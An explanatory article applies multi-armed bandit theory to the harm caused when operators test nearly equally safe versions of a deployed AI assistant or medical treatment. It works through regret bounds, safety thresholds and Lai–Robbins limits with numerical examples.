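# Harm accumulated while testing nearly equally safe versions of a deployed system

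## What counts as harm when versions of a system are compared in live use?

Operators of websites, medical treatments and AI systems often choose between versions by trying them on real users and recording the results. Until the operator can tell which version is worse, some users receive it. An operator can identify a plainly dangerous version quickly. When the versions are almost equally safe, each use of the worse one adds very little harm, but the operator needs many more uses to tell them apart, so the total harm can be greater than that from an obviously dangerous version.

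Suppose a company's AI assistant gives a harmful answer in 1% of uses. The company has built a candidate replacement whose true rate is 1.1%, but it doesn't know that yet. It splits 100,000 requests evenly between the two versions. On average, the current version will produce 500 harmful answers and the candidate 550. Depending on how harm is counted, the test caused 1,050 harms, 50, 25 or none.

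### The bandit model

The usual mathematical model for such a test is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler who has to find out by playing which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best. Each candidate version of the system is a variant, or an "arm" in bandit theory. The baseline is the variant now in use, whose performance the operator knows or can estimate well. An exposure, or a "round" in bandit theory, is one use of one variant by one user. The horizon, T, is the total number of exposures over which the operator counts harm.

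Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) set out a version of the model in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* in which every variant has two unknown averages, a benefit μ and a risk ν. At each exposure the operator picks a variant and observes one noisy sample of its benefit and one of its harm. The operator does not learn what another variant would have done for the same user. For the assistant the noise is severe, because each answer is either harmful or not and so yields a 0 or a 1, while the quantity the company wants to know is 0.011.

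What the company can compute is the observed frequency of harm after n exposures, ν̂, and around it a confidence interval, a range that contains the true risk with some high probability 1 − δ. Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls the half-width of this range the confidence radius and derives it from Hoeffding's inequality. For independent outcomes between 0 and 1, and an n fixed in advance, the radius is

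r = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Quadrupling the data halves the interval's width. If earlier results influence how often a variant gets used, n is itself random and the interval has to be somewhat wider. Suppose 110 of the candidate's first 10,000 answers are harmful. With δ at 5%, Hoeffding's inequality allows a true risk of up to about 2.5%, because it does not use the fact that harm is rare. A standard interval for a yes-or-no outcome takes this into account and runs from roughly 0.9% to 1.3%. That range still contains the baseline's 1%, so the company cannot yet say that the candidate is worse.

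### Origins

Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, asked how to act on limited data while more data come in. Suppose current evidence gives a probability P that the first of two treatments is better than the second. An operator who drops the second treatment at once has a 1 − P chance of giving everyone from then on the inferior one. An operator who instead divides patients in proportion to the probabilities puts an expected share 2P(1 − P) of them on the inferior treatment. At P = 0.9 those figures are 10% and 18%, so dividing patients is expected to put more of them on the inferior treatment at first, but it keeps producing data on both treatments, so the 18% can fall. This measure counts people on the inferior treatment without accounting for how much worse that treatment is, which matters a good deal when the two are nearly equal.

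Later statisticians used bandits as models of clinical trials. Berry (2025), who took part in this work, recounts its history in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*. Anscombe and Colton independently added the "patient horizon", which counts the patients who fall ill after the trial as well as those in it. Berry holds that treating a patient well in the trial matters as much as treating a later patient well, so the right design depends on the horizon. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, so the benefit to later patients may far outweigh the harm to participants, even in a trial with thousands of them. Tay–Sachs disease affects fewer than 50 newborns a year there, and a large trial would use up the population it was meant to help.

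In AI, the corresponding problem is called "safe exploration". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed it among a few research problems and noted that a sizable literature on it already existed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, defined it as respecting safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. The 2016 paper focused mostly on sudden disasters, such as a robot helicopter flying into the ground while trying something new. One remedy it discussed was to let a system explore freely wherever even the worst action does bounded harm. The 1.1% candidate could satisfy such a rule at every exposure and still add 50 harmful answers over 50,000 exposures.

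### Margins and gaps

Most definitions of harm start from a threshold α, the highest risk the operator tolerates. A variant is safe if its risk ν is at most α. Its safety margin is α − ν, which is negative if the variant is unsafe. Its excess risk, Γ = max(0, ν − α), is the amount by which its risk exceeds the threshold, or zero if it is safe. The best safe variant is the safe variant with the highest benefit. The benefit gap Δ of any other variant is how much less useful it is than the best safe variant, or zero if it is more useful but unsafe. The risk difference g is the gap between two variants' risks, which is 0.1 percentage points for the assistant and its candidate.

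These symbols follow Chen and colleagues, with one addition, g. Other papers use the same letters differently. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) uses Γ for the safety margin, and *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) uses Δ for the distance between the best safe action and the limit.

Two versions can have "similar margins" when both are safe or when only one is. If the company tolerates a risk of 1.5%, the baseline has a margin of 0.5 points and the candidate 0.4. The company could release either, and it has already decided to accept the extra harm from the candidate. If the company tolerates 1.05%, the margins are +0.05 and −0.05 points. The versions are still 0.1 points apart, but the candidate now exceeds the tolerated risk and has to be dropped. The test also has to detect a smaller difference,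 because finding out whether the candidate is safe means comparing it with the threshold, 0.05 points away, and not only with the baseline.

Real data can be this close to the safety limit. Chen and colleagues took figures from a phase 2 trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug and treated them as true averages. At 75 mg, 46.9% of patients responded and 18.4% had infections; at 150 mg, 46.5% responded and 20.9% had infections. The higher dose is safe by 0.1 percentage points if the limit on infections is 21%, but unsafe by 0.9 points if the limit is 20%.

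### Four totals

Suppose the company's threshold is 1.05%, so that the baseline is the only safe variant and therefore the best safe one. It is weighing two tests. A long test would split 100,000 requests between the baseline and the 1.1% candidate. A short test would split 20,000 requests between the baseline and a cruder candidate with a true risk of 2%. The expected totals are:

| Measure | Long test, 1.1% candidate | Short test, 2% candidate |
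|---|---|---|
| All harmful answers | 1,050 | 300 |
| Excess harm over the best safe variant | 50 | 100 |
| Excess harm over the threshold | 25 | 95 |
| Exposures to an unsafe variant | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The long test looks worse on the top and bottom rows and better on the middle two.

The total number of harmful answers mostly reflects the length of the test. In the long test, 1,000 of the 1,050 harmful answers would have occurred even if the company had tested nothing and served everyone with the baseline. In the short test, the same is true of 200 out of 300. Comparing the tests over the same number of users removes this distortion. The 80,000 users outside the short test also get answers, 800 of them harmful, which brings its total to 1,100, more than the long test's 1,050. Counting every incident is a poor way to measure the effect of the test itself, but it is useful for deciding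 how many reviewers or doctors to have on hand.

Excess harm over the best safe variant is the risk of the variant used minus the risk of the best safe variant, which serves as the reference, added up over all exposures. This comes closest to the ordinary idea of harm caused by testing, but it is a statistical quantity, and no one can identify which 50 of the candidate's 550 harmful answers would otherwise have been harmless. The result also depends on the reference. If the threshold is raised to 1.5% and the candidate is the more useful of the two variants, the candidate becomes the best safe variant. Serving everyone with it would have produced 1,100 harmful answers, so by this measure the test prevented 50, whereas against the baseline it caused 50. Both statements are correct, so a figure for excess harm is of little use unless the operator names the reference.

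Excess harm over the threshold is the sum of Γ across exposures. This measure suits an operator whose threshold marks a level of risk that users have accepted or a regulator has approved. With a threshold of 1.5%, both this measure and the number of unsafe exposures stay at zero for the 1.1% candidate however long the test runs, even though additional people receive harmful answers. Measures based on the threshold therefore don't reflect differences in harm between two safe variants.

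Counting exposures to unsafe variants treats a variant barely over the safety limit the same as one far over it. Chen and colleagues use the arthritis data to show the effect when safety gaps are small. With the infection limit at 20%, they would expect to need runs of about 100,000 exposures before the 150 mg dose gets less than about a third of them. They conclude that the count can grow very large because of "tiny, practically undetectable safety gaps", and prefer a regret measure that weights each exposure by the size of the shortfall in benefit or safety. That seems right for measuring damage, but an operator who has promised never to exceed a limit may still want the count, since each exposure over the limit breaks the promise.

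### A limit on every exposure or on the average

One of the answers given at the start, that the test did no harm, comes from averaging the two versions. A threshold of 1.05% allows for an expected 1,050 harmful answers in 100,000 requests, and the even split produces exactly that many because the baseline's rate is as far below the threshold as the candidate's is above it.

Gangrade and Saligrama describe this as "banking" safety in some rounds and "spending" it in others. Chen and colleagues give a starker case, in which one arm has a benefit of 1/2 and no risk, and the other has a benefit of 1 and harms everybody who receives it. If the limit applies only to the average, the best plan uses the harmful arm for a fraction α of all exposures. With α at 10% and 1,000 patients, this plan injures 100 people and still keeps to the limit. They object that one patient's safety does not offset another's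 injury, so a trial that alternates between useless placebos and effective but harmful doses protects none of the people on the harmful dose.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, distinguishes three ways of totalling violations. Terminal violation is the final sum over all rounds, so safe rounds offset overshoots. Hard violation adds up only the overshoots, with no offset for safe rounds. Budget violation falls between these two and is the largest net overshoot over any run of consecutive rounds. For a sequence that alternates between −1 and +1 over T rounds, the terminal, hard and budget violations are 0, T/2 and 1, respectively.

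For the assistant, each baseline exposure contributes −0.0005 and each candidate exposure +0.0005. If the company alternates strictly between the two, the terminal violation is 0, the hard violation is 25 harmful answers and the budget violation is 0.0005. If it serves the baseline to the first 50,000 users and the candidate to the next 50,000, the terminal and hard violations don't change, but the budget violation rises to 25. Aggarwal recommends the budget measure for things like batteries and credit lines, where a later surplus can restore what an earlier overshoot used up. The same reasoning applies to a team that reviews harmful answers and can catch up on quiet days. When harmful answers injure users, the hard violation is the better total, because later safe answers don't undo an injury.

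Much of the recent theory counts each safe round as zero violation, as *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) does, so that safe rounds cannot cancel violations in other rounds. This rule protects users less than it appears to if the operator chooses variants at random. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) follows what it calls standard practice: a round satisfies the constraint if the expected cost, averaged over the random choice of variant, is within the limit. A company that flips a fair coin between a safe and an unsafe variant can therefore meet a 1.05% limit on every request while half its users get the unsafe one. One can defend this on the ground that everyone faces the same 1.05% before the flip. That defence weakens once the operator knows which variant is unsafe and keeps flipping, and if a variant harms everyone who receives it, flipping amounts to choosing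 at random whom to injure.

Whether a method judges mixtures of arms or each arm separately can also affect how often it uses unsafe arms. Chen and colleagues simulated four arms with risks of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 under a limit of 0.5. They set the benefits so that the best plan used one safe arm alone, even with mixtures allowed. Over 50,000 rounds, two methods designed to choose among mixtures used the unsafe arm at least 8,000 times, while a method that judged each arm separately used it about 550 times.

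A limit on every exposure therefore has to apply to the variant a user actually receives. Because it applies to the variant's average risk across users, it does not limit the risk to a particular person who is more vulnerable than most. Gangrade and Saligrama distinguish two strengths of enforcement. Soft enforcement allows the capped total of excess risk to grow, but more slowly than the number of exposures. Hard enforcement requires that total to be zero with high probability, and an operator can achieve it only by starting from an option already known to be safe. The company's 1% baseline is such an option under a threshold of 1.05%, but it leaves a margin of only 0.05 percentage points.

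## Why can small differences in risk cause the most harm during a test?

The excess harm in a test is the risk difference g multiplied by the number of people who get the worse variant. Halving g quadruples the number of exposures needed to find out which variant is worse, so the excess harm doubles. The harm keeps rising as g shrinks, until the test needs more users than the operator has.

Suppose for simplicity that two variants are equally useful and both safe. The less risky one is then the best safe variant, and the excess harm is the extra harm from using the other. In bandit theory, "regret" is the total expected loss compared with using the best permitted variant from the start, which here equals the excess harm.

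### From averaging error to excess harm

If each answer scores 1 when harmful and 0 otherwise, and the assistant's true rate of harmful answers is p, a single score has variance (the average squared distance from the mean) p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add, so the count of harmful answers in n exposures has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n gives the observed frequency and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The frequency's typical error, or standard error, is the square root of this, so it falls as 1/√n, like the confidence radius.

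An operator can detect a difference in risk, g, only once the error in the estimate is somewhat smaller than g. After n exposures the error is about 1/√n, so detection takes roughly 1/g² exposures. Each exposure to the worse version adds g in expected harm, so the test causes about g × 1/g² = 1/g in extra harm, which grows as g shrinks.

A conventional significance test supplies the missing constant. The company declares a difference, in either direction, if the two observed frequencies lie more than 1.960 standard errors apart. Between identical variants this gives a false alarm in 5% of tests. To have an 80% chance of catching a real difference (the test's "power"), the company needs that difference to exceed the cut-off by a further 0.842 standard errors. So g has to equal 2.802 standard errors, whose square is 7.85, and each variant needs

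n ≈ 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / g²

exposures. Against the 1% baseline, three possible candidates come out as follows. The last column assumes an even split and a test that has to end at one million exposures in all.

| Candidate's true rate | Exposures needed per variant | Extra harmful answers | Extra harmful answers with at most one million exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,300 | 23 | 23 |
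| 1.1% | 163,000 | 163 | 163 |
| 1.01% | 15.6 million | 1,560 | 50 |

With unlimited users, the candidate closest to the baseline does the most harm, nearly 70 times as much as the one with double the baseline's risk. With a million users, the closest candidate can add at most 100 harmful answers, even if the company gives it to everybody, and the 1.1% candidate becomes the most harmful of the three. The company's planned test, which split 100,000 requests between the baseline and the 1.1% candidate, was too small. With 50,000 exposures per variant, the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference, and it would still have caused 50 extra harmful answers.

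### The most harmful difference

The conventional test's error rates are too high once the operator counts harm over the whole horizon T. Suppose the company tests the 2% candidate on 4,600 of its million users. It has a 20% chance of missing the difference, and if it then releases the candidate to everyone else, the mistake adds nearly 10,000 harmful answers. The expected harm from this mistake is about 2,000 answers, compared with 23 during the test itself. A longer test fixes this with fairly little added harm. The chance of a wrong conclusion falls exponentially with the number of exposures, so the company can cut it to 1 in T by lengthening the test by a factor of roughly log T. A mistake adds at most gT incidents, so if it happens with probability 1/T, it adds at most g on average, which is less than one incident.

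Jamieson, in *Some Notes on Multi-armed Bandits*, works this through for two variants whose outcomes are no noisier than a bell curve with variance 1. The operator uses each variant 8·log(4T)/g² times and then keeps whichever looks better. The expected excess harm is at most g + 8·log(4T)/g. It also cannot exceed gT, which is the cost of giving everyone the worse variant. Leaving out small terms, the excess harm is therefore at most

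min( gT, C·log T / g ),

where C depends on how noisy the outcomes are.

Imagine plotting this with g along the bottom and harm up the side. From zero, the graph climbs in a straight line with slope T. In this region the variants are so similar that the operator runs out of users before finding the difference. Further right, the graph falls as 1/g, because the operator finds larger differences sooner. The peak is where the two parts meet:

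gT = C·log T / g, so g = √(C·log T / T).

At that difference the excess harm is gT = √(C·T·log T).

In the company's own test, the most harmful candidate is the one whose difference from the baseline takes all the available exposures to detect. With one million exposures split evenly, that candidate has a true rate of about 1.057% and adds about 280 harmful answers. With four million exposures, the most harmful candidate differs from the baseline by half as much and adds about 560. The peak harm doubles when the number of exposures quadruples, so the peak harm per exposure falls by half.

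The bound C·log T/g is gap-dependent, meaning that it depends on g, the difference between the variants. It is useless for very small g, where it exceeds the total number of users. The bound √(C·T·log T) is a worst-case bound, which holds for any g. An operator who doesn't know g before the test can rely only on a worst-case bound.

### When the operator does not know the difference

The sample-size formula requires g, but the company is running the test because it doesn't know g. Any test length fixed in advance will therefore be too long for some differences and too short for others. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* bounds the regret from such a test. With N exposures per variant, the test itself can add up to N to the regret, if one variant always causes harm and the other never does. After the test, the operator may be using a variant that is worse by about √(log T/N),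 for up to T exposures. The best compromise is to set N near T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, which makes the worst-case regret also near T^(2/3). For a million exposures that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, before constants and logarithms.

An operator can reach the √T rate by letting the results decide when to stop. A rule called successive elimination alternates between the variants and drops one as soon as its confidence interval lies entirely on the worse side of the other's. If a variant is still in use after n exposures, the intervals overlap, so its risk can't exceed the best variant's by much more than √(log T/n). The extra harm from using it is therefore at most about n × √(log T/n) = √(n·log T). The operator doesn't need to know g to get this bound.

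Suppose an operator tests K variants over T exposures, and group the variants by whether their risk is within some small difference ε of the lowest. Those within ε add at most εT excess harm in total, because they share the same T exposures. Each of the others adds at most about (log T)/ε before the operator drops it. The total is therefore at most about εT + K(log T)/ε, which is smallest when ε = √(K(log T)/T) and is then of order √(KT log T). This grows with the square root of K, so testing eight variants instead of two doubles the worst case.

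The distance between a variant's risk and a safety threshold matters in the same way as the difference in risk between two variants. Chen and colleagues show that their method stops using an unsafe variant after about log T/Γ² exposures, where Γ is how far the variant's risk exceeds the threshold. Their worst-case bound is √(28·KT·log T) plus much smaller terms. With a threshold of 1.05%, Γ for the 1.1% candidate is just 0.05 percentage points. The company sets the threshold and doesn't have to estimate it, so only the candidate's variance enters the formula, but finding that the candidate is unsafe still takes about 340,000 exposures to it. Those exposures produce about 170 more harmful answers than the threshold allows and 340 more than the baseline would have produced.

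### A rule for rare harms

For rare harms, the sample-size formula reduces to something simpler. Suppose the candidate's risk is (1 + r) times the baseline's risk p, so that r = 1 means a doubling and r = 0.1 a 10% rise. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, and the two variances are close to p and (1 + r)p. The difference g is rp. Each variant then needs about 7.85(2 + r)/(r²p) exposures. Multiplying by g gives the excess harm:

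7.85 · (2 + r) / r.

Detecting a doubling of the risk results in about 24 extra incidents, a 10% rise about 165, and a 1% rise about 1,580. The baseline risk p cancels out, so these numbers are the same whether the harm normally affects one user in a hundred or one in a million.

Nearly all the evidence about a rare harm comes from the incidents themselves. To detect a doubling in risk, the company has to collect about 24 incidents from the baseline and 47 from the candidate. Collecting them takes a little over 2,300 exposures per variant if the baseline risk is 1%, and about 24 million if it is one in a million.

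Making a system very safe therefore doesn't reduce the number of incidents it takes to find that a new version is twice as risky. It only makes the test take longer. With few users, the test will never finish, and the cap gT keeps the harm below the figure in the rule. The rule counts every incident equally, which is a serious limitation when a deployed AI model could cause rare but severe harm and 24 extra cases would be intolerable.

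### Why a better method cannot avoid the cost

A sequential probability ratio test can need fewer observations than the conventional test because it evaluates the evidence after every outcome and stops once one explanation is sufficiently ahead. Jamieson compares it with a fixed-size test for deciding whether an average is zero or g. His simple bound for the fixed-size test is 8·log(2/δ)/g² observations, where δ is the permitted chance of error. The sequential test needs about 2·log(2/δ)/g² on average when δ is very small. That is a quarter of the fixed-size bound, but it still grows as 1/g².

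The reason is that outcomes from two similar variants carry little information about which variant produced them. Suppose the candidate's true risk is either p or q, and the company looks at its answers one at a time. A harmful answer is p/q times as likely under risk p as under risk q. A harmless one is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. Multiplying these ratios over all the answers gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour p over q. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each answer adds or subtracts a certain amount of evidence. If p is the true risk, the average amount per answer is

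kl(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if p and q are equal and positive otherwise.

The divergence from a 1% rate is about 0.0039 for a 2% candidate and 0.000049 for a 1.1% candidate, so each answer from the 1.1% candidate provides about one eightieth as much evidence. Suppose the company wants a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the true rate, or a log-likelihood ratio of about 6.9. The average evidence reaches that level after about 1,800 answers from the 2% candidate and 141,000 from the 1.1% candidate.

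The squared difference appears in two inequalities that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, use to compare upper and lower bounds:

2(p − q)² ≤ kl(p, q) ≤ (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)).

By the right-hand inequality, if the difference in risk is ten times smaller, each exposure provides at most roughly a hundredth as much evidence, no matter how the data are analyzed.

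*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* turns this into a limit on all decision rules. Each rule specifies a set of results for which the operator reports a difference. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a result in that set can differ by at most √(n·kl/2) between the two rates. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs the two probabilities to differ by 75 percentage points, so n·kl must be at least 1.125. For the 1.1% candidate, that requires about 23,000 exposures, even if the company knows the baseline's 1% exactly. The conventional formula gives about 85,000 here, so a better test might reduce the exposures by at most three quarters.

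### The Lai–Robbins bound

An operator who can switch variants after every outcome has more freedom than one who runs a single test. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) gives the least regret such an operator can have. Lai and Robbins considered clinical trials a "more worthy setting" for the problem than slot machines.

Their theorem covers rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the true rates are. Some such condition is necessary, because an operator who always uses the same variant has no regret at all if that variant happens to be the best. Under any rule that meets the condition, the operator must in the long run use a variant with risk p at least about

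ln T / kl(p, p*)

times, where p* is the risk of the best variant. The excess harm is g times this number. Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that achieve the minimum, so nobody can improve on it in the long run. Chen and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for variants that must also meet a safety limit.

The blog post *bandit theory part i* (2016) simplifies the bound to the familiar log T/g by leaving out a term that resembles a variance. That term makes a large difference for rare harms. The minimum is about 0.02·ln T/g when the best variant has a risk of 1%, and about 0.5·ln T/g when it has a risk of 50%.

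In a test with a million exposures, the formula gives about 3,500 exposures and 35 extra harmful answers for the 2% candidate, and about 282,000 and 282 for the 1.1% candidate. For the 1.01% candidate it gives 27 million exposures, which is more than the whole test. The theorem describes what happens as T grows with g held fixed, and at a million exposures the 1.01% candidate is still on the rising part of the graph, where the cap gT applies. Even for the other two candidates, the figures are only a guide at this horizon.

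The proof uses a technique called "change of measure", which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi present for two variants. The technique compares two possible worlds. In world A, the baseline has a risk of 1% and the candidate 1.1%. World B is the same except that the candidate's risk is slightly below 1%, which makes it the better variant. The operator doesn't know which world is the real one, but a good rule must use the candidate rarely in A and almost always in B.

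Suppose that in world A the rule often drops the candidate after somewhat fewer than ln T/kl exposures. Only the candidate's outcomes differ between the worlds, and with that many outcomes the log-likelihood ratio is usually somewhat below ln T. The same results are therefore less likely in world B by a factor somewhat smaller than T, so they occur there with probability somewhat larger than 1/T. When they do, the operator drops the better variant and leaves almost all T users on the worse one. Multiplying that probability by T gives an expected number of misplaced users that grows as a power of T, which contradicts the assumption that the rule works well everywhere. To be safe in world B, the operator has to keep using the candidate for longer in world A, where it is the worse choice.

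*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) calls this argument the standard approach and uses it to bound the chance of unusually large regret.

### The worst case cannot go below √T

The Lai–Robbins bound holds g fixed while T grows, so it is of little use at the peak, where g shrinks as T grows. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a separate proof for that case. In that proof, one of K variants, picked at random, succeeds with probability (1 + ε)/2, and the others succeed half the time. If T is below a small multiple of K/ε², the operator cannot reliably find the better variant. At every exposure, any rule has at least a 1 in 12 chance of choosing one of the others, and each such choice adds ε/2 to the expected regret. Over T exposures, the expected regret is therefore at least εT/24. Setting ε near √(K/T) makes this lower bound a constant multiple of √(KT).

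The upper bound derived earlier was larger than √(KT) by a factor of √(log T). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that a method called MOSS removes this factor. Its regret is at most of order √(KT) and, when the smallest gap is Δ, also at most of order (K/Δ)·ln(TΔ²/K). Near the peak, TΔ² is close to K, so the logarithm no longer grows with T. The worst-case regret is therefore of order √(KT), and no method can improve that rate.

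The constants are much less certain than the growth rate. For two variants with bell-curve outcomes of variance 1 and a million exposures, the formulas in Jamieson's notes give a lower bound of about 37 and an upper bound of about 11,000. The company's figure of 280 is below the upper bound mainly because a harm that occurs 1% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, and partly because the conventional test accepts more errors. An operator should use the theory to see how harm changes with g, K and T, and calculate the actual numbers from the system's own rates.

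An operator can protect one variant's users, but doing so makes it harder to find a better variant. Lattimore shows in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that if a method's loss relative to one variant never exceeds B, its loss relative to some other variant can be at least on the order of TK/B, where T is the number of exposures and K is the number of variants. With two variants and a million exposures, limiting the loss relative to the baseline to 100 means the loss could be on the order of 20,000 if the candidate is better.

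### Can an operator ignore negligible differences?

Telling a 1.01% candidate from a 1% baseline takes 31 million exposures, so a company running one test with a million users is right not to try. The wrong choice would add at most 100 harmful answers to the 10,000 that the baseline would produce anyway. If the company has no idea which variant is safer, an even split also causes no more harm on average than choosing one variant for everyone by coin toss, since each user has a 50% chance of getting the worse variant either way.

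*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) raises the same problem for a company testing ways to increase its revenue. Finding the best option may take too long when the top two are nearly equal. If the company stops early, it gives up the possible improvement, and the paper calls the choice of when to stop "a delicate question on its own".

Small differences matter more if the company tests a new version every week. Suppose each release is a little more useful than the last and raises the risk by 1% of its current value. A test on a million users has less than a one in ten chance of flagging such a change. After 50 releases, the rate of harmful answers will have risen from 1% to around 1.6%, although no single increase looked important. This assumes that releases tend to raise the risk. If they were as likely to lower it, most of the changes would cancel. The company can guard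 against drift by keeping some users on the original version. After ten releases, the gap from the original is about 0.1 percentage points, which a test with about 150,000 exposures per variant will detect.

Harm also adds up across tests. Fifty separate tests of a million exposures, each with a candidate whose risk differs from a 1% baseline by the most harmful amount, would cause about 14,000 extra harmful answers. A single test of 50 million exposures would cause about 2,000 at the most harmful difference for a test of that size. The single test causes less harm because the worst-case harm within a test grows only with the square root of the number of exposures.

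A test is also easier to justify when many requests will follow it, as a trial is when the disease is common. If the company expects a billion further requests, releasing the 1.01% candidate by mistake adds 100,000 harmful answers, so a test that adds 1,560 is easy to justify. With ten million further requests, the mistake adds only 1,000, so finishing the test would do more harm than choosing wrongly.

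## How little harm can a method cause if it may try unsafe variants?

An operator who chooses from a fixed list of variants, and may try unsafe ones, can keep the number of unsafe exposures to a multiple of log T. In the long run, no method does much better. The multiple is very large when a variant is barely over the safety limit and at least as useful as the safe ones, so a test may end before the operator has stopped using that variant. If the operator picks a setting on a continuous scale, such as a dose, the combined loss of benefit and safety grows as √T.

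### Counting lost benefit and excess risk together

The last section compared variants by risk alone, but Chen and colleagues also count lost benefit. In their definition of regret, each exposure adds the larger of the variant's benefit gap, Δ, and its excess risk, Γ. The best safe variant adds nothing, and a harmless but useless one adds its Δ. An unsafe variant adds at least its Γ, however useful it is.

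A low total therefore means that both losses are low, but it doesn't show how much of each there was. In the total, a one-point drop in the share of helpful answers also counts as much as a one-point excess in the share of harmful ones. An operator who considers a harmful answer ten times as bad as an unhelpful one can divide the benefit figures by ten before starting, or report the two losses separately.

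### The doubly optimistic rule

The basic method of Chen and colleagues starts by using each variant once. Before every later exposure, the operator takes four steps:

1. For each variant, compute L, the lowest risk that is still consistent with its record.
2. Permit every variant whose L is at or below the threshold α.
3. For each permitted variant, compute U, the highest benefit still consistent with its record.
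4. Use the permitted variant with the highest U, and record the benefit and harm that result.

Chen and colleagues call this "doubly optimistic" because a variant with little data gets the benefit of the doubt on both counts. An optimistic safety rule permits a variant until the data show it is unsafe, whereas a pessimistic rule forbids it until the data show it is safe, and so must start from a variant already known to be safe.

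Both limits use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the last section. If a variant has been harmful in a fraction ν̂ of its n exposures, L is the smallest q below ν̂ for which

n · kl(ν̂, q) ≤ ln t + 3·ln ln t,

where t counts all exposures so far. The operator finds U in the same way, looking above the observed benefit. Neither formula contains T, so the operator doesn't have to fix the length of the test in advance.

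The company's threshold is 1.05%. After 20,000 exposures, 10,000 of them to the candidate, the candidate has given 110 harmful answers. L is about 0.6%, below the threshold, so the candidate stays permitted. The rule's interval is wider than the standard one in the first section, which started at roughly 0.9%, because the operator checks it before every exposure, and a 5% chance of error at each check would exclude the best safe variant far too often.

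The right-hand side of the formula keeps growing with t, so L slowly falls for a variant that nobody is using. The operator will eventually permit that variant again and give it to a few more users. Unsafe exposures become rarer as the test goes on, but they never stop for good.

The method works because the best safe variant nearly always stays permitted. Chen and colleagues bound the expected number of exposures at which its L wrongly exceeds the threshold α by e·ln ln T + 4e, which is about 18 when T is one million. While the best safe variant is permitted, its U is normally at least its true benefit μ*, so any other variant can reach users only if its L is at most α and its U is at least μ*. Each use of a variant narrows the intervals around its risk and benefit. An unsafe variant leaves the permitted set once its risk interval is narrower than Γ, and a less useful one loses the comparison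 once its benefit interval is narrower than Δ.

### The larger gap sets the pace

Either kind of evidence is enough to stop the use of a bad variant, so the stronger kind decides how long it takes. For a variant with benefit μ and risk ν, the main term in the bound on its expected uses is

ln T / max( kl(μ, μ*), kl(ν, α) ).

The first divergence counts only if the variant is less useful than the best safe one, and the second only if the variant's risk is above the threshold. Adding up the bounds on each unsafe variant's uses gives a bound on the number of unsafe exposures. Multiplying each variant's bound by max(Δ, Γ) and adding up over all variants gives a bound on the regret. Each divergence grows as the square of its gap, so a variant's regret is roughly log T divided by the larger gap.

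Suppose the company's baseline gives a helpful answer in 65% of uses, and the 1.1% candidate does so in 60%. With a million exposures, the formula gives about 2,600 uses of the candidate, which produce about one harmful answer more than the threshold allows. The company stops using the candidate because it is less helpful, long before the company could have learned that the candidate is unsafe.

If the candidate is helpful in 70% of uses, only evidence about its risk can stop its use. The formula gives about 1.2 million uses before that happens, which is more than the whole test. Nearly all of the million users could therefore get the candidate, resulting in about 500 more harmful answers than the threshold allows and 1,000 more than with the baseline. The conventional test in the last section needed only about 340,000 exposures because it allows a much higher chance of error.

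The slow case is therefore a variant that is slightly unsafe and at least nearly as useful as the best safe one. Many of the candidates that companies will want to test fit this description, because developers usually propose replacements they believe are more useful.

Chen and colleagues checked how the larger gap affects regret in simulations of 20,000 exposures with three variants. In one set, the second variant was less useful than the first but well within the limit, and the third was more useful but over the limit by the same amount. In the other set, they pushed the second variant slightly over the limit and made the third only slightly more useful. Regret hardly changed between the two sets, and in both it fell as the larger gap grew.

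Their lower bound has almost the same form. Any method that works reasonably well on all problems must in the long run use the variant at least

ln T / ( kl(μ, μ*) + kl(ν, α) )

times. The proof again uses a change of measure. Here, turning the bad variant into the best one means raising its benefit and lowering its risk at once, so both kinds of evidence count and the divergences add. The method uses only the stronger kind, so it may use a variant up to twice as often as necessary. The full factor of two arises only when the two divergences are equal. If a variant is unsafe but more useful than the best safe one, its benefit divergence is zero and the upper and lower bounds agree. No cleverer method can therefore remove the main cost in the slow case.

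### Thompson sampling

A second family of methods follows Thompson's approach of dividing users according to the current evidence. For each permitted variant, the operator draws a random benefit from the range that its record makes plausible, then uses the variant with the highest draw. A variant with little data has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be tried. Chen and colleagues keep L as the test for permission and prove the same main term as before.

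Treating risk the same way, by drawing a random risk for each variant and permitting those whose draw is below the limit α, fails when the best safe variant is close to that limit. If its true risk equals α, about half the draws are above α however much data there is, so the operator keeps excluding it and using something worse. Regret then grows in proportion to T. In simulations of 10,000 exposures, Chen and colleagues found this linear growth at a safety margin of zero, and for small positive margins the regret rose roughly as one over the square of the margin. They also tried adding slack to the test, but regret was linear with too much slack, as it was with none.

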